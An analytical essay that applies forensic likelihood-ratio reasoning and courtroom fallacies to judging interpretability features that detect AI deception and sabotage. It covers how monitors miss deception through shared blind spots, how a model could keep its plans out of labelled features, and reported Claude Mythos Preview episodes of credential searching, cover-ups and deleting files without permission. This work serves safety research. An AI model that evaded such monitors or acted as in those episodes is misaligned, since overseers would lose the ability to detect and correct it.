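Suppose the team gives a 5% probability to its model being disposed to deceive. A model with that disposition deceives in one transcript in 1,000, and a model without it deceives in one in a million. The average base rate is then about 51 in a million, but neither kind of model has that rate. If the model is disposed to deceive, 8.3% of the feature's flags are correct, and if it isn't, about 0.009% are.

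A single flag barely helps the team decide which sort of model it has. In a randomly chosen transcript, the feature fires with probability 0.0109 if the model is disposed to deceive and 0.0100 if it isn't, so the LR for the disposition is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.01}{0.000001 \times 0.9 + 0.999999 \times 0.01} \approx 1.09$$

The flag raises the probability of the disposition from 5% to 5.4%. The same flag has a likelihood ratio of 90 for deception in that transcript, so a team that used that ratio for the claim about the model would overstate the strength of its evidence by a factor of more than 80.

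Counting flags over all million transcripts would help only if the false-alarm rate were known precisely. A model disposed to deceive would produce about 10,890 flags and one without that disposition about 10,000, a gap far too large to be chance. But a false-alarm rate of 1.09% instead of 1% would produce the same gap without any disposition to deceive, and Gao's thresholds missed their target by much more than that.

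Reading the flagged transcripts avoids this problem. If the model is disposed to deceive, a random sample of 100 flagged transcripts should contain about eight real cases of deception, and the chance that it contains none is less than one in 5,000. Finding none would be strong evidence that the model is not disposed to deceive, provided that the feature catches 90% of the model's deception and the readers can recognise it.

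## What does it prove when no deception feature fires?

The feature in the running example fires in about 10,000 of the team's million transcripts and does not fire in the other 990,000. If 10 of the million contain concealment, the 990,000 should include one of them, and nobody will read it. Developers rely more on the absence of a match than on matches, because they use a safety case to argue that nothing is wrong. Anthropic's risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted in *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), combines an assessment that "found no evidence" of dangerous misaligned goals with a claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them.

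Silence has a likelihood ratio (LR) of its own. If $h$ is the hit rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the feature stays silent in a share $1-h$ of deceptive transcripts and $1-f$ of harmless ones, so

$$\mathrm{LR}_{\text{silence}} = \frac{1-h}{1-f}$$

If a deception feature has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, the likelihood ratio when it doesn't fire is 0.1/0.99, or about 0.10, which cuts the odds of deception about tenfold. With a hit rate of 0.3 and the same false-alarm rate, the ratio is 0.7/0.99, or about 0.71, so a team that started at even odds would still put the probability of deception at 41%.

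The table keeps the false-alarm rate at 1% and varies the hit rate.

| Hit rate | LR for a match | LR for silence | Weight of silence in decibans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 | −20 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.10 | −10 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.51 | −3 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 0.71 | −1.5 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.96 | −0.2 |

A feature that catches three lies in ten can still provide good evidence of deception when it fires, but its silence is only weak evidence of honesty. For a feature that catches 90% of lies, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to one in a million would raise the likelihood ratio for a match from 90 to 900,000 but leave the ratio for silence at about 0.10. A developer therefore learns almost nothing about the strength of silence as evidence by measuring false alarms, however carefully.

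Lowering a detector's threshold makes an alarm weaker evidence of deception and the absence of one stronger evidence of honesty. When Cundy and Gleave set their lie detector to catch more than 99% of lies, an alarm had an LR below 10, but no alarm had an LR of around 0.01. Searching many features has a similar effect. If at least one of 1,598 deception features fires in 80% of harmless transcripts, a match is nearly worthless as evidence. But if at least one also fires in 99% of deceptive transcripts, the LR when none fires is 0.01/0.20, or 0.05. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls the hit rate critical for monitoring because a monitor may be the last line of defence. It suggests starting with a filter that takes little compute and misses little, then passing whatever it flags to more precise ones.

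### Too few known cases

The hit rate is harder to measure than the false-alarm rate, because known cases of deception are scarce. If a feature fires in all of $n$ independent cases, the highest miss rate compatible with that record, at 95% confidence, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a deception feature fires in every known case of deception it is tested on, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 63% for three cases, 10% for 29 and 1% for 299. When false alarms are rare, the likelihood ratio for the feature not firing is about equal to the miss rate, so a perfect record on three cases can't support a ratio below about 0.63.

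To obtain more cases, researchers train models to misbehave, called model organisms, and test their methods on them. In January 2026 Anthropic described a blind audit of five models, three trained to sabotage its internal work and two harmless. A human auditor, helped by an automated agent, had to identify the saboteurs. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so even a perfect result would be little evidence of how often the audit would miss saboteurs that do hide. In March 2026 Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours. A perfect record on 56 independent cases would lower the highest plausible miss rate to about 5%.

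That figure would apply to a real model only if the model deceived in much the same way as the model organisms. *Your model organisms might be fried*, a forum post, reports that most of the organisms it tested had far less coherent preferences than the models they came from. A model damaged in this way might deceive clumsily and activate features that a competent liar would not. In *Lessons from building a model organism testbed*, Clymer argues that variety matters more than realism, since someone who wants to know whether a vaccine will work looks for a trial on thousands of different people, not one on their own double. This is a good argument for building many organisms, but the people in a vaccine trial come from the population that will receive the vaccine. Model organisms come from researchers' ideas about how a model might go wrong, so all of them will lack any form of deception that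 nobody has thought of.

### Grosse's sketch

Roger Grosse's interpretability sketch, one of the *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* from November 2024, depends heavily on certain features not firing. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy for models that could cause catastrophic harm, and the sketch concerns a model that might be able to sabotage its developer or its own safety tests. The developer withdraws the model if features of high concern fire more than a handful of times. The sketch also has features of medium concern, which are a problem only in some contexts. A feature for lying might be one of these, since a model may properly lie while playing a character.

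The sketch's central claim is that the model "will be unable to accomplish organizational sabotage", or to undermine oversight, without triggering the monitoring of these features (quoted in a comment on *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*). This claim implies a hit rate close to 1.

Grosse proposed supporting this claim with contests in which a red team builds misaligned models and a blue team tries to catch them with the interpretability tools. Researchers would also switch off features in a model organism. If it stops misbehaving without a certain feature, the misbehaviour depended on that feature. They would also steer the model's internal representation of whether it is being tested or in real use, to see whether its behaviour changes.

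The withdrawal rule also requires a very low false-alarm rate. If "a handful" means five and the model handles a billion sessions, high-concern features can fire in no more than five harmless ones. A developer could get closer to that rate by raising the threshold, but the features would then miss more sabotage, and their silence would be weaker evidence for the safety case.

Goldowsky-Dill, then at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, asked how anyone would find a feature that fires only when a model is doing something catastrophic. A dictionary normally contains only features that fire on some of its training text. He considered several ways to find one. Researchers could look in an earlier version of the model, before its safety training, or run the model over transcripts of harmful behaviour that it had not written. They could also instruct or perturb the model to behave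 badly, although a developer would hope that no instruction could make its model attempt a catastrophe.

Features of medium concern are easier to find because they also fire in harmless settings. Researchers could find a deception feature while the model plays a shady car salesman, then hope that the same feature fires when the model assures a user that sabotaged code is safe. All of these methods depend on the feature carrying over from the setting where researchers found it to the setting that matters. Goldowsky-Dill thought they could gather enough evidence to make this likely, but would struggle to become highly confident.

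In a reply, the sketch's team agreed that the problem was open and might be very hard to solve with individual features. They suggested using circuits (groups of features that work together) or rules that combine features. For example, a monitor could raise an alarm if a feature for harmful intent fires while the features that attribute such thoughts to a fictional character do not.

A rule like this would make matches more informative. In the running example, the deception feature fires in half of harmless transcripts about deception. If a fiction feature is active in four-fifths of those false alarms but only one-tenth of the true alarms, the combined rule fires in 10% of harmless transcripts about deception and 81% of deceptive ones. The LR for a match rises from 1.8 to 8.1. But an extra condition can only make the rule fire less often, so silence becomes weaker evidence against deception.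 When deceptive transcripts are compared with ordinary work, the LR for silence rises from 0.10 to about 0.19. A model could also avoid the alarm by presenting its plan to itself as a story.

The sketch also assumes that a model cannot work out how to suppress its own features unless training rewards it for doing so, and it notes that a real safety case would have to justify this. One forum commenter proposed testing the assumption by asking Claude to write a travel guide to San Francisco while activating its Golden Gate Bridge feature as little as possible, then checking whether larger models do this better. If they do, the hit rate may be lowest for the most capable models, which are the ones the safety case is about.

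### Estimates from 2024

Other commenters estimated how much such a safety case could achieve. Their figures are personal judgments from 2024, not measurements, but the formula for when no deception feature fires shows what each one implies.

One commenter accepted that experiments that switch features off would provide some evidence about which features contribute to sabotage, but saw no reason to conclude that sabotage is impossible without those features. Other combinations of features might also produce it, and cleverer models would probably find more ways to do it.

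Another commenter was more hopeful, provided the feature was necessary for misbehaviour in every case across a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and researchers found it without much tuning on those cases. The commenter would then be at least 80% confident that it would catch any particular attempt, and thought this would cut the risk more than fivefold if the developer could prove what had happened and shut the model down. An 80% hit rate would leave a fifth of attempts undetected, which corresponds to a fivefold reduction. But the commenter doubted that anyone would find such a feature.

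A third pointed out that the sketch involved only three model organisms, and put the chance that the monitoring would fail completely in real use at roughly one in three, even if it worked on all three. Suppose that a failed monitor fires in 1% of transcripts whatever the model does, and that a working one has a hit rate of 0.9. The LR for silence is then

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.99 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.1}{0.99} \approx 0.40$$

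so the tenfold cut in the odds becomes a cut of two and a half.

The most pessimistic estimate came in a comment on *The Checklist*, a September 2024 essay on AI safety by the leader of an Anthropic research group. The commenter gave interpretability less than a 10% chance of reducing risk tenfold compared with simpler methods, and less than a 20% chance of reducing it threefold. If the reduction came entirely from catching attempts that those methods miss, interpretability would have to catch 90% of those attempts for a tenfold reduction and 67% for a threefold one.

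### A thousand suspicious features

Two years later, researchers still have no agreed way to show that a search for dangerous features was thorough enough. In their survey, Barez and colleagues call false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of interpretability. They imagine a team examining a model after safety training. The team picks the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds that none contributes to deception, and concludes that the model is now safer. But it did not check features with harmless-sounding labels, which can also influence deception.

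This worry is realistic. DeLeeuw and colleagues got a model to confess by turning up a feature labeled as linking words in formal declarations, which nobody would put on a list of suspicious features.

Barez and colleagues give a second hypothetical example, in which a team finds no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computations. We can estimate what these searches are worth. Let $c$ be the probability that deception, if there is any, would involve the part the team examined, and let $s$ be the probability that the team would recognise it there. If the team raises no false alarms,

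$$\mathrm{LR}_{\text{silence}} = 1 - cs$$

If deception is equally likely to be anywhere and the team never misses it in the part they examine, the 30% search has an LR of 0.7. For the 1,000 features, $c$ can differ from their share of the dictionary because the team chose them for being suspicious. If half of all deception would involve these features and the team would recognise it 80% of the time, the LR is 0.6. This is some evidence that the model is not deceptive, but much less than "we found nothing" suggests.

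Finding nothing among the 1,000 features is also very weak evidence that training made the model safer. Training may have removed the deception or moved it to features outside the list, and the team would find nothing in either case. Barez and colleagues describe a similar example, in which a team reports that it has removed a deceptive circuit after a backup pathway has taken over. Shah and colleagues see the same ambiguity whenever a developer trains a model against a detector and the bad behaviour disappears. They recommend checking a model with different techniques from the ones used to train it.

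Barez and colleagues want teams to state how much of a model they examined. A team that looked at the most influential tenth of a model's components should report that it found no deception circuit in that tenth, not that the model has none.

### Inspecting every feature

A team could avoid the problem of unexamined features by examining all of them, which would make $c$ in the formula above equal to 1. Enumerative safety aims to do this by listing every feature in a model, inspecting each one, and concluding that the model contains nothing capable of the dangerous behaviour. *The Checklist* calls it a "north-star" goal for Anthropic's interpretability research and expects that major successes short of it could still supply some of the strongest parts of a safety case.

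The fact that no deception feature fires can't prove that a model isn't being deceptive unless the list of features is complete. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the features left up to 35% of the variance in the model's activity unexplained. A better dictionary would reduce that share, but Barez and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can reproduce a model's activity without carrying out the same computation, so the model may have a mechanism for deception even if the autoencoder has none.

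Somebody would then have to inspect the features, and at one minute each, the 34 million in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary would take one person about 280 working years. A language model could label them all for around $6,800 at Paulo and colleagues' prices, but any errors in the labels would carry over into the inspection. In that dictionary, 65% of the features did not fire once in 10 million tokens. The team could not skip these to save time, because a feature that fired only during a catastrophe would look the same as a dead one.

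The team would also have to consider how features work together. A model could deceive someone using one feature for what the user believes, another for the model's goal and a third for a false statement, each harmless alone. A dictionary of 34 million features has nearly 600 trillion pairs, and even more groups of three.

Even a careful explanation of a mechanism can turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues cite work on networks that do far less than a language model. The networks were trained to carry out group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. Researchers explained the networks' algorithm in 2023. Others argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and a third group showed in 2025 that both explanations were incomplete.

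Some leading researchers now expect less from interpretability. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in 2025 that he had once hoped to reverse-engineer models fully but now sees interpretability as one useful tool among many. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still writes of the "tantalizing possibility" that interpretability will succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful. Even that success might well fall short of enumerative safety, which can't rule anything out without an almost complete account of the model.

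### Silence in many transcripts

Transcripts in which the deception feature doesn't fire add up as evidence against deception only if the feature's misses are independent. Without that independence, a million such transcripts may not settle the matter, even if one alone cuts the odds of deception tenfold.

In a million transcripts, the feature in the running example will fire thousands of times on harmless text. Silence across the whole set therefore has to mean that people read every flagged transcript and found no deception. Suppose that the model deceived someone in $k$ of the transcripts. With probability $b$, the feature has a blind spot that covers this model's whole way of deceiving, so it misses every case. Otherwise, it misses each case independently with probability $m$. The LR for silence, compared with a model that never deceived anyone, is

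$$\mathrm{LR}_{\text{silence}} = b + (1-b)\,m^k$$

The table shows the result for three features, each of which misses 10% of deceptive transcripts overall.

| Deceptive transcripts | All misses independent | Half of misses from a shared blind spot | All misses from a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.053 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.050 | 0.1 |

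The LR cannot fall below $b$, however many transcripts the team collects. The blind spot limits the weight of silence just as laboratory error limits the weight of a DNA match, because one fault can explain every result. If the team thinks there is a 5% probability that its model is disposed to deceive, silence reduces this to about 0.3% if $b$ is 0.05, but only to about 1.6% if $b$ is 0.3. The team can't tell from the silent transcripts which value is right, because a feature with a blind spot stays silent just as it would if there were no deception to find.

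Barez and colleagues warn that interpretability tools fail silently, for example when a feature stops tracking its concept on unfamiliar inputs. A model might also lie without mentioning deception, as in the Secret Hitler games, where the features labelled "deception" mostly stayed inactive.

Adding a second method helps only if it catches cases the first misses. The table applies here too, with methods in place of transcripts: two methods that each miss 10% of cases have a combined LR of 0.01 if their misses are independent, but 0.053 if half of the misses are shared. Moustafa and colleagues found that detectors built on features and detectors built on raw activations failed on the same kinds of lie, so negative results from both may be only slightly stronger evidence than a negative result from one. Behavioural tests have different weaknesses, but a model that recognises a test and keeps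 its plans out of the labelled features would pass both the test and the feature check.

Shah and colleagues advise developers to have separate groups build and attack their safeguards against misuse, so that the groups are less likely to overlook the same things. Researchers can also look for blind spots directly. In May 2026 Anthropic released SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of transcripts that evade AI monitors by exploiting their blind spots. A similar collection for deception features, covering kinds of lies that the features' developers had not considered, could lower $b$ more than another million transcripts in which no deception feature fires.

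## Which courtroom errors recur when a match is reported?

A team can measure a feature's hit rate and false-alarm rate correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Lawyers, expert witnesses and judges have made this mistake for decades with blood, hair and DNA evidence. In *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, Thompson and Schumann (1987) described two opposite versions of it, each named after the kind of lawyer they had heard it from.

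### The prosecutor's fallacy

The prosecutor's fallacy treats the probability of the evidence given innocence as the probability of innocence given the evidence. An experienced prosecutor made this error when he told Thompson and Schumann how he calculated the probability of guilt from a blood match. He reasoned that if one person in ten has the blood type, an innocent defendant has a 10% chance of having it, and concluded that the defendant was 90% likely to be guilty.

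The same method fails badly on a simpler question. Suppose that every lawyer owns a briefcase and that one person in ten owns one. The prosecutor's method gives a 90% probability that any man with a briefcase is a lawyer. If one person in 200 is a lawyer, the true figure is 5%. The probability of guilt after a blood match also depends on the other evidence. If that evidence put the probability at 20%, the match raises it to 71%.

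A safety team would commit the fallacy by writing, "This feature fires in only 1% of ordinary transcripts, so there is a 99% chance that the model was deceiving someone." In the running example, with 10 real cases in a million transcripts, the true probability is about 0.09%. The team could correctly write, "This feature is 90 times as likely to fire when the model is deceiving someone as when it is doing ordinary work." Reversing that statement to "The model is 90 times as likely to have been deceiving someone as doing ordinary work" repeats the fallacy.

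The fallacy is easy to miss when the prior probability is close to one half because, as Thompson and Schumann point out, it then gives nearly the right answer. At even odds, the probability of deception given a match is 98.9%, and the fallacy gives 99%. Researchers often test lie detectors on equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers, as with DolusChat's paired answers. A team could find that 99% of its flags are right on such a test and wrongly expect the same in ordinary use.

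Defence lawyers commit the prosecutor's fallacy too, as *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* notes, and a developer defending its model could do the same when a feature doesn't fire. It might write, "The feature misses only 10% of deceptive transcripts and it didn't fire, so the model is 90% likely to be honest." If other evidence had already put the probability of deception at 90%, the feature's not firing would reduce that only to about 48%. The developer should say that the feature is about ten times as likely not to fire if the model is honest as if it is deceiving someone.

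### The defence attorney's fallacy

The defence lawyer makes the opposite mistake. If 1% of people have the killer's blood type, about 10,000 people in a city of a million have it. The lawyer correctly points this out, but wrongly concludes that the match is irrelevant because it shows only that the defendant belongs to a large group.

Nearly all of those 10,000 people have no other connection to the crime, whereas the defendant was a suspect before anyone tested the blood. Even if the police had no other evidence and everyone in the city were equally likely to be guilty, the match would raise the probability of the defendant's guilt a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in 10,000. Thompson and Schumann suspect that several appeal judges have made this mistake, and they cite *People v. Robinson*, a New York case from 1970. A match on even a blood type shared by four people in ten has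 a likelihood ratio (LR) of 2.5.

For a feature, the fallacy would be, "This feature fires in about 10,000 harmless transcripts, so its firing here means nothing." The count is correct in the running example, but the match still raises the odds of deception from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,100, and it can be decisive when there is other evidence. Suppose the model, while sorting files, reports saving one that does not exist, and this alone makes deception 10% likely. If ordinary work is the right alternative to compare with deception, and the missing file doesn't itself affect whether the feature fires, the match raises the probability to 91%. The team could write, "The feature also fires in many harmless transcripts, so the match alone leaves deception improbable, but it multiplies the odds of deception by 90."

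Sometimes a match provides almost no evidence. When the team searched 1,598 features for any that fired, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1.25. That match is weak evidence because it is nearly as common in harmless transcripts as in deceptive ones. The number of harmless matches alone does not show this, because it also depends on how many harmless transcripts there are.

Thompson and Schumann found that the defence attorney's fallacy can be very persuasive. They gave 73 students a murder case in which the victim had wounded the killer with a knife. A detective noticed a neighbour wearing a bandage and put the probability of the neighbour's guilt at 10%. The neighbour then turned out to have the killer's blood type, which one person in 100 has. Each student read two arguments, one for each fallacy, in either order, and said after each what the detective should now believe.

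The correct answer was 92%, but the students' answers averaged 28%. Fifty students accepted the defence argument, 21 accepted the prosecution argument, and only 16 rejected both. Of the 146 answers, 82 gave the blood match no weight, and only four were 99%, the figure that the prosecutor's fallacy implies.

The prosecution argument may have backfired. Of the 37 students who read it first, 18 gave the match no weight before they saw the defence argument. Thompson and Schumann suggest that these students sensed something wrong with the argument and so rejected the evidence too. The students answered alone, so the experiment doesn't show what a jury would do after discussion. Still, a developer that overstates a match risks the same reaction from a sceptical reader.

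### The source probability error

A jury convicted Troy Brown of raping a neighbour, a nine-year-old girl, in Nevada in 1994. A DNA expert, Renee Romero, testified that his profile matched the semen and that one person in 3 million would share it. The prosecutor asked her for a percentage and, according to the trial transcript in a National Academies teaching module, had her write 99.999967% on a blackboard and subtract it from 100%. He then asked whether the remaining 0.000033 was the likelihood that the semen was not Brown's.

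Romero said she preferred "one in 3 million", but when the prosecutor pressed her, she agreed that his version was "not inaccurate". In his closing speech, he told the jury they could be "99.999967 percent sure".

In *McDaniel v. Brown* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court called the exchange a classic example of confusing the random match probability with the probability that someone else was the source. This is the source probability error, a form of the prosecutor's fallacy that concerns the source of the DNA rather than guilt. Romero could have avoided it by saying, "If an unrelated man left the semen, there is one chance in 3 million that Brown's profile would match it."

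How much the error mattered depends on the other evidence. The National Academies module shows that the blackboard figure is almost exactly right if that evidence gave Brown a 50% chance of being the source. If it gave him only a 1 in 10,000 chance, the probability that someone else was the source would be about 0.33%, which is 10,000 times the blackboard figure but still small.

Brown's brothers made a bigger difference. Romero had put the chance that a brother would match at one in 6,500. Another expert later put it at one in 263, and put the chance that at least one of the two brothers living nearby would match at one in 132. If Brown and those two brothers had been equally suspect, the probability that one of the brothers was the source would be about 0.75%, more than 20,000 times the figure on the blackboard. But the Supreme Court noted that both brothers had been sober and had gone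 to bed early.

Two lower federal courts had set the DNA testimony aside because of these errors and ruled that the remaining evidence could not support the conviction. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed and held that the match was still powerful evidence. Discarding a match because somebody overstated its weight is close to the defence attorney's fallacy.

The concept a model was representing when a feature fired corresponds to the source of the DNA. A team makes the source probability error if it writes, "This feature fires in only 1% of transcripts that have nothing to do with deception, so we are 99% sure that the model was representing deception." In the running example, one harmless transcript in 50 is about deception, and the feature fires in half of those, so only about half of all flagged transcripts involve deception even as a topic. The team should write that the feature fires in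 1% of ordinary transcripts and 50% of harmless transcripts about deception, and then say how common each kind is.

### The ultimate issue error

The appeal court in Brown's case explained Romero's mistake and then made another. It said that a match between Brown's DNA and the semen "would prove his guilt", and that Romero had testified to a 99.99967% chance that he was the attacker. She had testified only about the source of the semen. The Supreme Court said it was a further error to equate the probability that a defendant is the source of the DNA with the probability that he is guilty, unless guilt is the only explanation for the DNA. This is called the ultimate issue error, because guilt is the ultimate issue for the jury. It probably did little harm here, since nobody had offered an innocent explanation for how Brown's semen could have got there.

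Innocent explanations are much more common for features, and accounts of Claude Mythos Preview show how easily a report can omit them. Anthropic wrote in its detailed analysis of the model's aggressive actions that active features often "indicate some degree of awareness that the action is unsafe, or violates rules". But it also wrote that, in the episode where the model searched for credentials, neither the features nor the activation verbalizer gave "clear evidence that the model knew its actions were explicitly wrong".

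Two retellings stated the finding more confidently than the original. The blog post monkfrom.earth's *Claude Mythos Preview* reported that features for concealment and manipulation had fired during the cover-ups, and added, "The model wasn't confused. It knew what it was doing." A news article in Transformer said that interpretability techniques "suggest the model knew exactly what it was doing", but its headline, *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, left out the qualifier.

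These retellings make the ultimate issue error. The features are evidence that the model was representing concealment. To say that it knew it was deceiving someone, a writer also has to show that the model applied the idea to its own conduct, rather than, for example, just recognising a familiar kind of exploit.

Anthropic is partly responsible. Its detailed analysis is cautious, but the opening summary says without qualification that the early versions were aware their actions were deceptive. A list of key findings says that the model "often recognizes transgressive actions as such while taking them". *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of the incidents, nearly copies Anthropic's sentence when it says that the model "was internally aware its actions were deceptive". Anthropic used similar language for a later model, Mythos 5, whose summary says that interpretability analyses "indicate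 that it is aware" that its reckless actions are transgressive.

Reporters can also attribute a motive to the model based on a feature's label. When the model emptied files that it had no tool to delete, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired. Transformer reported that the model "did the action it perceived as shameful anyway". Anthropic had again allowed this interpretation by writing that ignoring an implied restriction is something the model "internally represents as morally wrong".

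monkfrom.earth makes another mistake, which a court would consider serious. It presents a sentence about adding "innocuous-looking entries" to a file as the model's "own internal narration". The sentence came from the activation verbalizer, which is a separate model. The post treats a witness's description as the defendant's confession.

The conclusion may still be true. In the episode with the leaked answer, the model's written reasoning about what would look plausible is good evidence that it meant to mislead. A fair report would say, "Features labelled 'avoiding suspicion' and 'strategic manipulation' were active as the model widened its interval. This suggests the model was representing those ideas, and its written reasoning suggests it meant to mislead." The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* is more careful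 here than the other retellings, and says only that Anthropic's tools surfaced features related to concealment.

Anthropic has since begun to separate the two claims. For Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge scores what interpretability tools find in each test transcript from 1 to 10, according to a forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. For a score of 6 or more, the findings must connect a state, such as suspecting a test, to a concrete choice the model makes. A state that is present but unconnected to any action scores 5 or less. The distinction is useful, but weak evidence also scores 5 or less, so a reader can't tell from a score of 4 whether the evidence is weak or the state is unconnected to any action.

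### Claims of uniqueness

People may also assume that a rare match means nobody else would match. At Brown's trial, the prosecutor asked whether his parents would have had to have 6,000 children for two of them to share a profile, and Romero agreed. When the defence lawyer asked whether it could just as easily be the second child, she said "Sure". A chance of one in 6,500 doesn't mean that 6,499 children without a match have to be born first.

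The same applies to one in 3 million. Among 3 million unrelated people, the chance that at least one has the profile is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{3{,}000{,}000}\right)^{3{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.63$$

A safety team claims uniqueness when it writes, "This feature fires only when the model is deceiving someone." Even if the team tested 1,000 harmless transcripts and saw no false alarms, the false-alarm rate could still be about 0.3% by the rule that PCAST applies to small samples. That would mean 3,000 false alarms in the team's million transcripts. The team should write, "The feature did not fire in any of 1,000 harmless transcripts, so its false-alarm rate is probably below 0.3%."

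A dictionary may contain hundreds of features with similar labels, but "the deception feature fired" suggests that there is only one. The team should therefore report the feature's number and how many others it checked.

### Overstated association

Perhaps the best-documented errors in reporting matches are those of the FBI's hair examiners, who compared hairs under a microscope and told juries whether a hair from the crime scene could have come from the defendant. In 2015, after reviewing old trials, the Justice Department and the FBI acknowledged that this testimony had been flawed for more than two decades before 2000. *DOJ, FBI acknowledge flawed testimony from unit* (2015) reports that 26 of the 28 examiners had overstated matches in ways that favoured the prosecution.

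The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), which helped with the review, reports in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project* that examiners gave evidence against the defendant in 268 of the trials reviewed so far, and that the jury heard erroneous statements in 257 of them. At least 35 of the defendants were sentenced to death, and the review found errors in 33 of those cases. The Washington Post, as quoted in Mediaite's *FBI Hair Analysts Reportedly Gave Faulty Testimony in 95% of Cases*, reported that examiners had testified to the "near-certainty" of matches and supported this with incomplete or misleading statistics.

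A hair match is worth something, but far less than that. The National Academies module includes results from a study that checked FBI examiners' conclusions against DNA tests. Where DNA indicated that two hairs had the same source, the examiners had reported an association in all 69 cases. Where DNA showed different sources, they had still reported one in 9 of 26. If the DNA results are correct,

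$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{69/69}{9/26} \approx 2.9$$

This figure is rough because it comes from only 26 pairs of hairs from different people. It would raise even odds to a probability of about 74%, well short of near-certainty.

An examiner can exaggerate the evidence before anyone combines it with a prior, which is a different error from the prosecutor's fallacy. A safety case makes this error when it says, "Features strongly associated with deception link the model to a cover-up." The word "strongly" suggests that somebody has measured the association, but often there is only a label. In that case, a more accurate sentence is, "A feature labelled 'concealed or deceptive actions' fired, but we have not measured how often it fires in similar harmless transcripts, so we do not know how strong this evidence is."

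### Which wordings help

Thompson and Schumann tested in another experiment whether an expert's wording affects these errors. They gave 144 students a case in which a man in a ski mask robbed a liquor store. The police caught a suspect nearby and found the mask in a bin, with a hair inside that looked just like the suspect's. Half the students read that there was "only a two percent chance" of the hair matching if he was innocent. The others read that 2% of people have such hair, or about 20,000 people in a city of a million.

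| Wording | Prosecutor's fallacy | Defence attorney's fallacy | Average estimate of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a match if innocent | 16 of 72 | 6 of 72 | 72% |
| Percentage and number of people | 3 of 72 | 12 of 72 | 53% |

Giving the number of people cut the prosecutor's fallacy from 22% of students to 4%. The defence attorney's fallacy doubled, though that difference could more easily be due to chance. The count of prosecutor's fallacies is approximate because the researchers included every student who answered exactly 98%, which would have been the right answer for a student who had started at 50%.

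Neither wording led students to the correct answer. If they had updated their own starting estimates correctly, their average would have been 93%. The wording that better prevented the prosecutor's fallacy produced an average further from 93%.

Other experiments with mock jurors had mixed results. In one, verdicts depended on the strength of DNA evidence however the expert explained it, but they depended on the strength of shoeprint evidence only when the expert gave a match probability. In another, with 223 people, the form of the testimony did not significantly affect the verdicts.

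Thompson and Schumann suggest that courts could require experts to give percentages and numbers of people, but warn that jurors may then undervalue the match or ignore it. They consider overvaluing a match the main danger in a trial, since a jury that ignores a match is no worse off than one that never heard about it. A safety team has to worry about undervaluing a match too, because ignoring a genuine warning could lead it to release a dangerous model.

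The team could instead give both counts: "In a million transcripts like these, we would expect about 10 cases of concealment. The feature would fire in 9 of them and in about 10,000 harmless transcripts." The second sentence guards against the prosecutor's fallacy. Readers can also see that the match is some evidence of concealment if they compare how often the feature fires in concealment cases (9 in 10) and in harmless transcripts (1 in 100). Thompson and Schumann didn't test this wording, so it may have other problems.

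The forensic website DNA-VIEW recommends the shorter formula "common source, or unlikely coincidence" for DNA matches, which is hard to misread as a probability of guilt. A feature match needs at least one more alternative, because a deception feature may fire on harmless text about deception, which is neither deception nor a coincidence. The team could write, "Either the model was deceiving someone, or it was handling text about deception, or the feature fired for an unrelated reason." This wording doesn't weight the alternatives, but it includes the possibility of harmless text, which "the model knew what it was doing" leaves out.

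## How should a safety case state the weight of a match?

A developer that has measured a feature's hit rate and false-alarm rate still has to decide whether to report the weight of a match in its safety case as a number, a phrase such as "strong support", or both. European forensic laboratories have had a common guideline on this since 2015, when the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) published its *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science*. ENFSI asks the expert to state two competing propositions, work out the likelihood ratio (LR), and report it as a number, as a phrase that stands for a range of numbers, or as both. The table gives ENFSI's example scale of phrases, with a result from the earlier calculations beside each one.

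| LR | Support for the first proposition over the second | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A model's dictionary contains a deception feature (1.01) |
| 2 to 10 | Weak | An FBI hair match (2.9) |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate | The deception feature fires, against ordinary work (90) |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong | Two deception features fire, against the mixed rival (159) |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong | A one-in-a-million DNA profile, with a laboratory error rate of one in 10,000 (9,900) |
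| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong | A DNA match, against a full brother (100,000) |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong | A DNA match, against an unrelated person (a trillion) |

The expert finds the LR before looking up the corresponding phrase, which makes it harder to choose a phrase by intuition. Neither the LR nor the phrase gives the probability of either proposition.

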